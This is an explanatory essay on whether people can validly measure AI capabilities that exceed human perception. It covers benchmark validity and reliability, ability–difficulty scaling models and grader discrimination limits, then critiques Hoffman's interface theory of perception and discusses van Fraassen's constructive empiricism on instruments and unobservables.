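# Can people validly measure AI capabilities that exceed human perception and understanding?

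## What it means to measure a capability, and where people enter

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. People write most of the tasks, supply most of the correct answers and decide what the scores mean. This works fairly well as long as people can recognise a good answer. It is less clear whether it works when a system detects signals in a medical image that no radiologist can see, or writes a proof too long for any mathematician to read. People may still be able to measure such abilities, much as they can measure temperatures too hot to touch, or the scores may become meaningless.

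In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, each with a right answer, the grader can check the answers to only 70. On the other 30, a wrong answer looks just as plausible to the grader as a right one. Two systems both solve all 70 checkable problems. System A also solves 10 of the remaining 30, and System B solves 25, so their true scores are 80 and 95. The grader cannot determine those scores by reading the answers. If the grader accepts every plausible answer, both systems score 100. If the grader rejects every unchecked answer, both score 70. If the grader tosses a coin for each unchecked answer, both have an expected score of 85, and any gap between them is due to luck.

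### Scores and what they stand for

B's advantage is a difference in *capability*, meaning what a system can do across a range of tasks. People can observe a system's performance, meaning its answers to particular problems, but not the capability itself. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions. That score describes only the model's performance on those 500 questions, while the claim that the model reasons well also covers questions with other wording, other formats and uses outside the test.

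The *construct* is the property that the test makers intend to measure, such as reasoning ability. The *instrument* is the whole procedure that turns performance into a score: items, answer key, grader and scoring rule. Grading is part of the instrument because it can lose differences that the questions reveal, as it did with the two systems in the made-up case. A *criterion* is whatever people check a score or verdict against, such as a later diagnosis, a won game or an expert's label. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that statisticians infer from the pattern of observed scores, and formal treatments usually represent a capability as one.

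*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different graders, agree. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* defines it as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the test-takers rather than from the items or leftover noise. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. A test can be reliable without having construct validity. For example, two graders who both accept everything plausible will agree perfectly about Systems A and B.

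*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents tested on simulated customers. If the simulation misrepresents how some customers speak, graders can agree on every score and the scores will still reflect that distortion. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the field as a whole. Still, readers of many of these papers cannot judge whether the scores are reliable, which is easier to establish than whether they are valid.

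### Five points of human entry

People enter an evaluation at five points. They choose the construct, write the items, supply the key, grade the answers and set the unit.

Test makers often treat choosing the construct as a formality. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) use a common definition of a benchmark, the standard kind of test for AI systems: a dataset together with a metric, which people present as representing some task or ability. They cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had either a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure or no definition. If nobody has settled what "reasoning" covers, good graders and an accurate answer key cannot establish whether the score measures it.

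Item writers can only pose problems that occur to them, and they have to guess how hard those problems are. Their guesses are not very good. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, describes a statistical analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks. In one of them, GPQA-Diamond, the writers labelled their physics, chemistry and biology questions by difficulty. The median question labelled "expert" was about as hard for the models as the median question labelled "hard undergraduate". NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions difficult, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, writers who want items that separate very strong systems can't rely on their own judgment of difficulty. Some items can also be passed without the ability they are meant to test. Caban cites a set of airline-booking tasks in which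 agents that did nothing passed 38%.

The answer key, the list of answers that count as correct, contains mistakes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, reports a method by Truong and colleagues for finding them. The method looks for questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, such as those that models with high total scores tend to get wrong and models with low totals tend to get right. They tested it on nine benchmarks, and in the best case human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. For example, one key treated exponential depreciation as linear.

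Wrong answers in a test's key distort scores most at the top of the scale. If five answers in a key of a hundred are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95, while one that repeats the key writer's mistakes scores 100. Experts confirmed the 42 mistakes, so the count includes only those they could recognise once somebody had pointed to the question. It leaves out mistakes that experts share.

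Grading is a separate step, in which someone or something decides whether an answer matches the key or, if there is no key, whether the answer is good. A program often does this, but people wrote the program. One bug that Truong and colleagues found was a grader that marked "$7.00" wrong because the key was "7".

### Ability, difficulty and the choice of a unit

Setting the unit is the least visible of the five, since a score out of 100 seems to come with a unit already. It does, for that one test. But 90 on an easy test and 60 on a hard one do not lie on a common scale, and putting them on one takes a model. The usual *ability–difficulty model* makes the chance of success depend on the difference between two numbers:

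P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7.

Applied to people and test items, this is the Rasch model. Replacing the item with an opponent gives the Bradley–Terry model, where the chance of winning depends on the difference between two strengths. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show how to derive the Bradley–Terry model from the Rasch model in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. If two candidates attempt the same problem and we count only the occasions when exactly one of them succeeds, the problem's difficulty cancels out of the calculation. With abilities of 2 and 1, the chance that the stronger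 candidate is the one who succeeded is 73%, however hard the problem was.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, have the same form but different units. After every game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected result. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between artifacts that AI models produced, gives the usual conversion, in which 400 Elo points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, so one unit in the formula above is about 174 Elo points.

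The formula doesn't fix where zero lies, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves its predictions unchanged. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, with one extra number per benchmark for how steeply its scores rise with ability. They chose to set the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its steepness to one. On that scale, the original GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5, in its strongest setting, scored 2.65. Fitting the scale required no human reference point, but Ho and colleagues concede that such numbers mean little to a reader by themselves, so they also related the scale to the time that people need for a task.

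An instrument's *ceiling* is the level above which it gives different systems the same score. Suppose that, in the model, two systems with abilities of 5 and 7 take a test of 100 problems of difficulty 0. Their chances on each problem are 99.3% and 99.9%, so nearly half the time both will get a perfect score. On problems of difficulty 6, they would succeed 27% and 73% of the time. Such ceilings are common. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks had become saturated, meaning that the best systems' scores were bunched together at the top. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Using harder problems solves this as long as somebody can write and mark them.

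Estimates are less reliable at the hard end of the scale. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them and the data came from the flat part of the curve. They also assume that one number can describe a system, which they acknowledge "is of course not the case". For example, Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark with images.

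Stanford AIMS Lab points out that AI systems have one advantage over people as test subjects. A person remembers a question, so nobody can ask the same person a hundred times afresh. Evaluators can do this with a language model, which lets them directly estimate its chance of success on a single item. They can then test whether ability minus difficulty accounts for the success rates across all models and items, which psychologists mostly have to assume. Passing this test would show that the scores behave like a quantity, but it might be the wrong one, such as the amount of test material that a model has memorised.

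The Rasch model would still give Systems A and B in the made-up case the same ability estimate. It takes verdicts of success and failure as its input and estimates ability only from the total number of successes, which is the same for both systems.

### What a judge cannot register

The grader in that case was not careless. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) states the problem in general form. Mahran assumes that a verdict depends on an input only through what the judge perceives. If the judge cannot tell two inputs apart, they produce the same perception and therefore get the same verdict. In symbols, if P(s) is what the judge perceives on receiving s, and the verdict is some function g of that perception, then P(s) = P(s′) implies g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)). A judge's *discrimination limit* is the set of differences that the judge cannot perceive, so the judge's verdicts cannot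 depend on them.

This is close to a truism, but it rules out some remedies that might seem natural. Paying the grader more, or asking for a second reading, helps only if the grader notices something new. Inconsistency does not help either. Mahran treats randomness as part of the input, which covers a grader who tosses a coin and whose verdicts therefore vary independently of whether the answer is correct. The sharp classes are an idealisation, since many pairs of inputs are hard but not impossible to tell apart, and for those, many judgements together may reveal a faint signal.

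A limit on what people can perceive unaided is not necessarily a limit on what they can measure, because the judge can be a person with tools. Mahran allows the analyst to define the judge as a bare AI model or as the model with its tools, and new tools can then produce new classes. The same choice applies to people. A programmer may be unable to tell two programs apart by reading them, but then run both and see one crash.

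A system can also tell inputs apart without being able to do anything useful with them. A program that copies its input to its output distinguishes every input but solves no problems. Telling two problems apart is still necessary for competence when they have no correct answer in common, because a system that cannot do so must get at least one of them wrong. In general, passing a test puts a lower bound on a system's ability but no upper bound.

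### Existence, variation and knowledge

Disputes about whether some test "really measures" an ability tend to run together whether the property exists, whether the score varies with it, and whether people can know that it does. Stanford AIMS Lab takes its definition of validity from Denny Borsboom, and it has two conditions: the construct exists, and variation in the construct causes variation in the scores. Gathering evidence that the conditions hold is a further job. (Other theories of validity divide the work differently.)

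The capability a test is meant to measure may not exist. "Reasoning" may turn out to be a loose name for several unrelated skills, in which case no test can measure it. Scores alone may not show whether a capability exists. Suppose that four test items fall into two pairs and that results on all four correlate. Two related abilities could produce exactly the same correlations as one general ability with a special skill for each pair. Philosophers of science debate whether unobservable things in general exist under the heading of scientific realism.

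A test score can vary with something other than the property it is meant to measure, even when that property exists. The textbook describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with problems copied from a popular tutorial site. The rankings hardly change from one run to the next, so the reliability is excellent. But the leading models are the ones whose training data included the site, so the scores vary with memorisation even though coding ability is real. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) provides a real example, from a reanalysis of results on a public leaderboard of language models. The standard statistical method extracted one dominant factor that appeared to be largely a stand-in for model size, though a reader might well have taken it for general ability.

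Knowledge can be missing even when the other two conditions hold. If a machine correctly grades all of Systems A and B's answers to the 30 difficult problems, the systems score 80 and 95, and these scores are valid by Borsboom's definition. But the people who read the scores cannot confirm this by looking at the answers, because right and wrong answers still look alike to them. They could not tell these scores from the same scores produced by accident by a faulty machine.

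People who cannot judge an ability directly need other evidence that a test measures it. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests intervening on the causes of the ability, for example by changing a model's training data, and checking whether the score changes as expected, though it acknowledges that clean interventions are rare. The more familiar method is to compare the score with a criterion. If the criterion had to be a perfect measure of the same ability, anyone who had one would not need the test. But it can be a different kind of evidence, and people can sometimes recognise a result without understanding what produced it. For example, a beginner who could not follow any move of a grandmaster's plan can still see that it ended in checkmate.

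## Evolution simulations: does selection favour accurate perception?

People rely on ordinary perception whenever they check a measurement, even one designed to replace human judgment. A beginner has to see the board to recognise checkmate, and anyone who reads a score has to see the number. Perception is *veridical* when its contents match the true state or structure of the world. Vision scientists have often assumed that human perception is mostly veridical, because ancestors who saw more accurately should have survived more often. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that natural selection favours perceptions that hide the truth.

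In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, Hoffman compares what people perceive to a computer desktop. A text file may appear as a green rectangle, but the file itself is neither green nor rectangular. The icon is useful because it lets the user edit the file without dealing with voltages and magnetic fields. Hoffman argues that space and time are a desktop specific to our species, and that physical objects are its icons. He thinks shape and distance are the wrong vocabulary for describing reality, which is a stronger claim than that people sometimes misjudge them. In his view, something still exists when nobody is looking at a snake, but it isn't a snake and doesn't resemble one.

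Hoffman's theory is compatible with ordinary caution. He says he avoids picking up rattlesnakes for the same reason he doesn't carelessly drag a file's icon to the trash. The icon isn't a literal picture of the file, but a user who doesn't take it seriously can lose months of work. The reasons for believing the theory come from evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread through a population when the successful ones leave more descendants.

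### The territory games

*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) simulates organisms competing for territories. In the simplest game, three territories each hold between 1 and 100 units of food, and two players choose one after the other. A "truth" player sees the exact amounts and takes the best territory available. A "simple" player sees green if the food exceeds some boundary and red otherwise. It picks a green territory at random, or a red one if none is green. A player's fitness is the food it gets minus a penalty for the information it used.

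The simple strategy drove truth to extinction for most positions of the boundary. It used 3 bits of information, compared with about 20 for truth, and because looking takes time, the rules let it choose first whenever it met a truth player. Choosing first made a large difference. With the boundary at 58, close to the best position, the paper's formulas give a simple player an average of 69.7 units against a truth player, while a truth player gets 63.0 against another truth player. Against a simple player, simple gets 59.1 and truth gets 55.1, so simple does better against both opponents even when nothing is deducted for information.

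This result doesn't yet favour an interface strategy. Every green territory contains more food than every red one, so the simple player's colours preserve the true order of the amounts. Mark and colleagues call strategies like this, which reflect only part of the world's structure, "critical realist". An interface strategy need not preserve that order.

To make scrambling useful, Mark and colleagues changed the payoffs so that a middling amount was best, as with salt or water. They compared truth with two players that each saw only three colours. The critical realist's colours marked low, medium and high amounts. The interface player used one colour for amounts near the ideal, another for amounts somewhat above or below it, and the third for both very low and very high amounts. The table gives the average payoffs against an interface opponent. In the right-hand column, 10% of truth's average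 payoff is deducted for the information it uses, and the deductions for the other two are much smaller because they use less information.

| Strategy | Information is free | Truth pays 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 64.46 | 58.01 |
| Critical realist, three colours | 59.05 | 58.66 |
| Interface, three colours | 61.77 | 61.38 |

When nothing was deducted for gathering information, the truth strategy scored highest and took over the population. When the deduction exceeded about 4.3% of the truth strategy's payoff, the interface strategy took over. The threshold was lower in more complicated environments: 2.8% with thirty territories, and 0.5% with thirty resources in each territory. The critical realist strategy died out whenever the population included the interface strategy.

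Mark and colleagues deducted from each strategy's score both for seeing and for storing what its percepts were worth. The truth strategy had to store a separate value for each of 100 amounts, and by their formula this storage makes up about 77% of its total deduction in the three-territory game. An organism that saw exact amounts but remembered only that amounts near 50 are good would lose far less. The truth strategy's defeat is therefore due in large part to storing payoffs inefficiently.

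The contest between the two three-colour players is fairer, because they see equally many categories and face the same deduction from their payoffs. The interface player scored about 5% more at every size of deduction. If too little food and too much are equally bad, an organism gains nothing from telling them apart, and it can use the spare colour to mark finer differences in value. This advantage depends on how the payoff changes with the amount of food. If more food were always better, ordering the territories by value would give the same result as ordering them by amount.

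Mark and colleagues conclude that selection *can* drive accurate perception to extinction, but they explicitly do not claim that it always does. They list many simplifications, including an environment that never changes and organisms that never learn. In his later chapter, Hoffman makes the much stronger claim that accurate perceptions never outcompete equally complex ones tuned to fitness. He relies on a theorem as well as simulations.

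### The Fitness Beats Truth theorem

The theorem comes from *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (manuscript 2017, journal version 2021). In its model, each world state *w* has a probability and a payoff *f(w)*, the fitness that an organism gains by choosing something in that state. A perceptual map assigns each state to one of a limited number of signals. Several states usually produce the same signal, so an organism that receives signal *x* can't tell which of them produced it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each, P(*w* | *x*).

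Two strategies then choose between the available signals. The "truth" strategy works out the likeliest state behind each signal, looks up the payoff of that one state, and picks the signal with the highest result. The "fitness-only" strategy averages over all the states behind a signal, weighting each payoff by its probability:

F(x) = Σ P(w | x) · f(w)

It picks the signal with the highest average. Suppose that an organism has to choose between two signals with the following states behind them.

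| | Possible states (probability, payoff) | Payoff of the likeliest state | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | (0.5, 2), (0.3, 9), (0.2, 8) | 2 | 1.0 + 2.7 + 1.6 = 5.3 |
| Signal 2 | (0.6, 4), (0.4, 1) | 4 | 2.4 + 0.4 = 2.8 |

The truth strategy compares 2 with 4 and picks signal 2, which earns 2.8 on average. The fitness-only strategy compares the signals' average earnings, 5.3 and 2.8, and picks signal 1. The truth strategy loses because it ignores the even chance that signal 1 comes from a state much better than the most likely one.

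The fitness-only strategy can never have the lower expected payoff when it chooses freely, since it picks the signal with the highest one. Prakash and colleagues put the strategies into a contest in which two organisms want territories and the one that chooses second has to take what remains. If the strategies favour different signals, fitness-only earns more against either kind of opponent and eventually takes over. If they favour the same signal, it may not. The theorem is therefore a claim about how often they agree. Over all possible payoffs and probabilities, it puts the chance that fitness-only strictly dominates at no less than

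(n − 3) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of signals. The bound is 50% for five signals, 80% for eleven and 98% for a hundred and one.

The step that produces this fraction is doubtful. Prakash and colleagues count *n* ways for the strategies to agree and divide by the n(n − 1)/2 ways of pairing the signals, which gives a 2/(n − 1) chance of agreement. But n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of *different* signals, so it doesn't include the cases of agreement. If both strategies chose at random and independently, they would agree with probability 1/n, and the stated bound would be conservative. But their choices aren't independent, because both tend to choose signals whose most likely state has a high payoff.

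In a finite world where each signal comes from exactly one state, the signal identifies the state with certainty, so the two strategies always make the same choice and neither can dominate, however many signals there are. The manuscript mostly considers a continuous world with finitely many signals, which excludes this case. But payoffs in such a world may still vary little among the states that produce each signal, and then the strategies will usually agree too. Prakash and colleagues assume that payoffs and probabilities have no general relation to each other and that payoffs can change abruptly from one state to the next. The bound is plausible under those assumptions, but it is much less clear that the payoffs an animal gets from food, water and predators vary this way.

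Prakash and colleagues argue that irregular payoffs are the normal case, because functions that rise or fall steadily are a tiny minority of all possible functions. Such functions are indeed rare. Eleven amounts with eleven different payoffs can be ranked in 39,916,800 ways, and only two of these rankings rise or fall steadily with the amount. But payoffs in nature are not assigned at random. In most of those rankings, an organism could not use the value of five units of food to predict the value of six, so it would have little reason to perceive amounts.

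### Does the theorem compare perceptions?

Even if the bound is right, it isn't obviously about perception. Both strategies use the same perceptual map, so they receive the same signals and confuse the same states. They therefore have the same discrimination limit, in the sense used in the previous section. They differ in how they use the signals, because one acts on a single best guess and the other weighs all the possibilities. Decision theorists already knew that weighing all the possibilities does better.

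The winner also uses more information about the world. To calculate 5.3, it needs the correct probability of every state behind signal 1, while the loser needs to know only which state is most likely. If the fitness-only organism wrongly gave the three states probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it would expect 2.65 from signal 1, choose signal 2, and do no better than its rival. An organism that represented the probabilities accurately and then maximised its expected payoff could reasonably be called a truth-seeker, and it would behave exactly like the "fitness-only" strategy.

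Prakash and colleagues give two replies to this in the manuscript. First, they count the ranking of signals as part of perception, so two organisms with the same map but different rankings perceive differently. This is a legitimate choice of words, but ranking only relabels the signals, and relabelling doesn't change which states an organism can tell apart. Second, they explain that they needed a common framework to let the strategies compete, and that they reject the idea of perception as inference about the objective world. The abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), presents the result as conditional on that idea. For the sake of argument, they accept vision scientists' assumption that perception infers the state of the world, then try to show that the inference brings no advantage.

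It shows that one kind of inference brings no advantage. Prakash and colleagues chose the most likely state because this gives the best chance of naming the true one, and they acknowledge that Bayesian models can use other rules. A better reply for Hoffman would be that an organism needn't calculate anything, since selection could build in a preference for signal 1. Such an organism would earn 5.3 without having any beliefs about states, true or false. However, it would still prefer signal 1 after the payoffs changed, and the most detailed reply to Hoffman starts from this point.

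This objection does not apply to the 2010 games, which do compare different perceptual maps. A contributor to a discussion on Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, raised another objection to Hoffman's simulations. On this view, a strategy is veridical if organisms form perceptual states in response to the things those states are about, and the simulations never specify what any state is about. In the territory game, for example, the interface player's colour for the extremes is inaccurate if it stands for an amount of food, but accurate every time if it stands for "far from the ideal amount", which is a fact about the territory and the animal. Hoffman's definition of truth as the preservation of order is precise, but it counts accurate perception of this kind of fact as a failure.

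### What happens when goals change

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, observe that the simulations behind the interface theory gave each organism only one task. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog only lays eggs, seeing very fresh and very salty pools as the same does it no harm. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, seeing those pools as the same will lead it to look for food in salty ones.

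Berke and colleagues tested this with simulated evolution. The world contained eleven resources in a fixed order, and an organism saw each as red or green. A perceptual system counted as veridical if all the reds lay on one side of all the greens. Each population had 1,000 organisms, which made 100 choices per generation and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, with occasional mutations. The organisms always knew which task they were performing and could act accordingly, but each saw a given resource as the same colour in every task. None of the payoffs rose or fell steadily along the order, because that would have favoured veridical systems from the start.

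Berke and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations for each number of tasks. A veridical system became the most common in 8% of populations with one task, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The variety of the tasks mattered more than their number. With just two tasks, a veridical system became the most common in every population when the tasks' payoff curves overlapped by only 10 or 11%, and in 91% of populations when the curves overlapped by about half.

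Hoffman and Manish Singh had considered several goals as early as 2012. Berke and colleagues quote them as seeing "no principled reason why" additional goals should make perception veridical, and as leaving the question open until somebody had modelled it. The simulations do model it, and their results go against that expectation. Prakash and colleagues respond differently to the problem of changing payoffs. They argue that both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment, so fitness-only still does at least as well. But a fitness-only organism must then recalculate its expected payoffs whenever its goal changes, and it can't do this without the probabilities of the world states. The organism with a built-in preference for signal 1 has not kept those probabilities. The argument also treats the perceptual map as fixed, while Berke and colleagues ask which map will evolve.

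The interface theory could still hold if perception itself changes with the goal, so that an apple looks one way to a hungry person and another way to someone who wants to throw it. Berke and colleagues doubt that perception works like this. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, which suggests that beliefs and aims have limited influence on what people see. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that this claim is controversial and make their conclusion conditional on it.

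Berke and colleagues use a very modest standard for "veridical" perception, which only has to divide eleven things into low and high without mixing them up. Their result also requires that neighbouring resources have similar payoffs, and that tasks outnumber the dimensions an organism can perceive, since an animal with a separate sense for every task could keep a separate interface for each. They suggest that a dung beetle may perceive through an interface because it has few uses for a ball of dung.

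Information about space plausibly serves many goals. The distance to a tree matters to an animal that wants to climb it, hide behind it or avoid the leopard in it. The payoffs differ but the distance is the same, so an animal that perceives the distance can use it for all three goals. Hoffman has a general answer to arguments from successful movement, such as the objection that people can land spacecraft on Mars. He cites another theorem, the Invention of Symmetry Theorem, according to which organisms could perceive three-dimensional space, act in it with perfect coordination and predict the results to any accuracy, even if the real world had no such structure. They could infer from their success only that the world has at least a certain number of states.

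The theorem shows that successful navigation doesn't logically guarantee a spatial world, but few people who argue from success think it does. They think a spatial world explains the success better than the alternatives, and the theorem doesn't assign a probability to any explanation. Hoffman's world remains possible, but he needs the evolutionary argument to show that it is likely.

### Signals that help only in combination

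The philosopher Manolo Martínez argued in 2019 that usefulness drives representations towards truth, and presented what he called a family of counterexamples to the interface theory. *When Does Less Information Pay?*, a 2026 preprint by Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, identifies the relevant factor as information that is useful only when an organism combines several signals. For example, suppose a red berry is edible in summer and poisonous in autumn, while a green berry is poisonous in summer and edible in autumn. If summer and autumn are equally long, an organism can't tell whether to eat a berry from its colour alone or from the season alone. A sense tuned to the value of colour alone would treat red and green as the same, but the organism has to distinguish both the colours and the seasons to work out which berries are edible.

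A defender of the interface theory could reply that one signal meaning "edible" would be enough. That is true if a single organ has access to both the colour and the season. But if the colour and the season are available only to separate organs, neither organ can produce that signal, and each has to send the rest of the brain information about the world that has no value by itself.

Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues examined this kind of problem by listing every possibility in a very small world. It has four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and fifteen ways to group them into categories. The three tasks are to report the first digit, the second digit, and whether the two differ. The third has the same structure as the berry problem. Grouping 00 with 01 and 10 with 11 keeps one bit of information and allows perfect answers on the first-digit task. Merging 00 with 10 and leaving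 the other two states separate keeps 1.5 bits on average, but allows correct answers on that task only 75% of the time, because 00 and 10 need different answers.

So an organism with less information can do better, as Hoffman maintains, but it does better because it keeps the right distinctions. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also compared each grouping with finer versions of itself, which keep all its distinctions and add others. Of the 135 comparisons on single tasks, the finer grouping allowed higher accuracy in 90 and equal accuracy in 45. It never did worse because an organism can ignore distinctions it doesn't need, and it did better when the coarser grouping lacked a distinction that the task required.

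An organism with a coarser grouping can still win if using information lowers its payoff, because it can avoid a larger penalty than it incurs through extra mistakes. This fits the 2010 contest, in which truth beat the two three-colour players when information carried no penalty and lost to them when the penalty was large enough. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues don't claim to have tested the Fitness Beats Truth theorem, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. They point out that the number of bits an organism keeps doesn't settle whether its picture of the world is true, and that their payoffs measure accuracy on a task rather than reproduction. Their enumeration does show which part of the case against truth depends on a penalty for using information.

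### Does the theory undermine its own evidence?

Hoffman uses the theory of evolution to argue that physical objects don't exist when nobody perceives them. But biologists' evidence for evolution comes from physical objects, such as fossils, animals and DNA. If these exist only when someone perceives them, it is hard to see how they can support his argument.

Hoffman raises this objection himself. He replies that the theorem needs only variation, selection and retention, the abstract core of evolutionary theory. This core, called "universal Darwinism", also applies to things like the spread of ideas. Organisms and DNA helped biologists discover it, but Hoffman thinks we can now discard them. He accepts the consequence that DNA doesn't exist when no one perceives it. In his view, something exists that makes us perceive DNA when we look, but it isn't DNA and it isn't in space or time.

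This reply defends only the mathematics, which would hold in any world. To draw the conclusion about people, Hoffman also needs to know that selection shaped human perception and that the payoffs had the irregular form the theorem requires. The evidence for this comes from people looking at fossils, breeding pigeons and comparing species. If what people see reveals nothing about reality except a minimum number of states, those observations can't show that anything in reality varied, competed and reproduced.

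He could instead argue by reductio, assuming that perception is accurate, accepting the biology that follows from looking at the world, and deriving the conclusion that perception is not accurate. This contradiction would mean that at least one assumption is false, but the false one could be that payoffs vary without pattern, that an organism has only one goal, or that a truth-seeing organism acts on its best guess and ignores every other possibility. All three are easier to give up than the belief that snakes exist when no one perceives them.

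### What is left for instruments

A more modest version of the theory survives these objections. Selection rewards perception for guiding action, and rewards accuracy only as far as it helps with that. Organisms will therefore often perceive different states of the world as the same when the differences don't matter to them, especially if they have few goals or if getting the information would take a lot of time or energy. We can't infer that a percept resembles its cause just because it is useful. People could still see much of the world as it is.

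Hoffman himself extends the stronger version to science. In his contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), he argues that observation is the foundation of science and that its basic terms, including space, time, objects and causality, are adaptations of our species and not insights into reality. In his view, instruments don't solve this problem, because people perceive the instruments too. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen distinguishes what people can observe unaided from what they can't, but for Hoffman the pointer on a dial is as much an icon as the electron it is supposed to detect. He wouldn't be persuaded by agreement between instruments either, judging by his reply to the objection that everyone sees the same snake, which is that members of one species construct similar icons.

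Measurement can still work even in this case. The perceptual maps in these models assume that a person's percepts depend only on the state of the world, including the person's body. If so, two readings that look different must come from different states. For Systems A and B from the previous section, the scores have to differ when the systems differ in the relevant way, and people have to be able to tell 80 from 95. The digits don't have to resemble anything about the systems. Random variation makes this harder, since the same system can then produce different readings, but repeated readings help. Whether the scores vary with the ability depends on the instrument, and people can investigate it by checking predictions. Hoffman accepts that the interface supports reliable prediction, as his answer about the spacecraft shows.

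The interface theory would change what a successful measurement means. Borsboom's definition of validity requires that the construct exists and that it causes the scores to vary. Hoffman denies that physical objects have causal powers, so on his view it would be a useful fiction to say that a computer's ability caused its score, just as it is to say that moving an icon to the trash deleted the file. He also says such fictions are harmless for most scientific purposes. The same would be true of thermometers, school exams and tests of superhuman mathematics, so someone who trusts the first two can't use the interface theory as a reason to distrust only the third.

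The modest version bears more directly on abilities that exceed people's own. Human perception evolved to serve the goals of human ancestors. Their many goals may have made it accurate about distances and ripe fruit, but none depended on spotting a faint pattern across thousands of pixels in a scan. People can't expect to perceive such patterns unaided. They need an instrument that makes the patterns visible and a way to check whether it does so correctly.

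## Microscopes: believing in what no one can see

Microscopes show patterns too fine for the naked eye, so nobody can check the picture by looking at the specimen directly. Philosophers of science disagree about what this entitles people to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* defines *scientific realism* as a view that recommends believing in both the observable and the unobservable things that our best theories describe. Bas van Fraassen proposed an influential alternative, *constructive empiricism*, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Hoffman's interface theory denies that even snakes exist when no one perceives them, whereas van Fraassen accepts that they do, and his doubts begin with things too small to see.

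### Where van Fraassen draws the line

Van Fraassen calls a theory "empirically adequate" if everything it implies about observable things is true, including things that nobody ever looks at. He holds that science aims only for empirical adequacy, not truth about unobservable things. A physicist who accepts the theory of electrons commits herself to working with it and using it to explain things, but she can stay agnostic about whether electrons exist. She may also believe in them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains, van Fraassen claims only that science doesn't require the belief. He prefers the weaker commitment partly because it is less risky, since a theory can be false about electrons and still be right about everything people could observe.

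He uses "observable" to mean observable by human beings without instruments. His reason, quoted in *Grounded empiricism* (Votsis, 2025), is that a human organism is "a certain kind of measuring apparatus" with limits that physics and biology can describe. The moons of Jupiter are observable because people could in principle travel there and see them, but blood platelets aren't, because no one could see one unaided from any position. On this view, someone looking into a microscope observes an image and can remain agnostic about the platelet.

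### Window panes and microscope eyes

Maxwell (1962), in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities*, had already attacked the idea that the line between observable and unobservable things matters. He imagines a scientist, Jones, who lives before microscopes and blames infectious diseases on tiny organisms he calls "crobes". Disinfection cuts the death rate by 40% in ten years. Some philosophers still call the crobes useful fictions, and others treat them as shorthand for statements about who will fall ill after touching what. Then somebody invents the microscope, and Jones sees the crobes in detail.

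The story assumes that the microscope shows crobes, which van Fraassen would question. Maxwell anticipates this objection and has some of his philosophers insist that the instrument shows only a shadow. He answers with a series of cases: looking through a window pane, glasses, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one. Nobody thinks that people who wear glasses see only shadows, and no later step seems to be the point where seeing stops. A mutant who could see X-rays would draw the line between the observable and the unobservable somewhere else. Maxwell concludes that any such line depends on our physiology, our current knowledge and the instruments we happen to have, so it can't be used to decide what exists.

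Van Fraassen can accept most of this. He agrees that "observable" is vague, but vague words are still useful if they have clear cases. He says that human limits affect what humans should believe, not that platelets are less real than tables, so Maxwell's conclusion about existence doesn't contradict his claim.

It remains unclear why the limits of the eye should matter so much to belief. Paul Churchland raised this objection in 1985. People can change where they are but not how big they are, and he thought this accident was far too weak to separate what science tells us about from what it doesn't. He also imagined humanoids born with electron microscopes attached to their left eyes, who would say that they see viruses. A human looking through an electron microscope with her left eye is in the same functional position, yet van Fraassen tells her to be agnostic about viruses.

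Van Fraassen replied that viruses become observable if we count the humanoids as members of our "epistemic community", the group whose science is in question. If we don't, the humanoids reliably indicate only what a human with an electron microscope does. His position is consistent, but it means a decision about membership can change what people have reason to believe about viruses, even though nobody has learned anything new about them.

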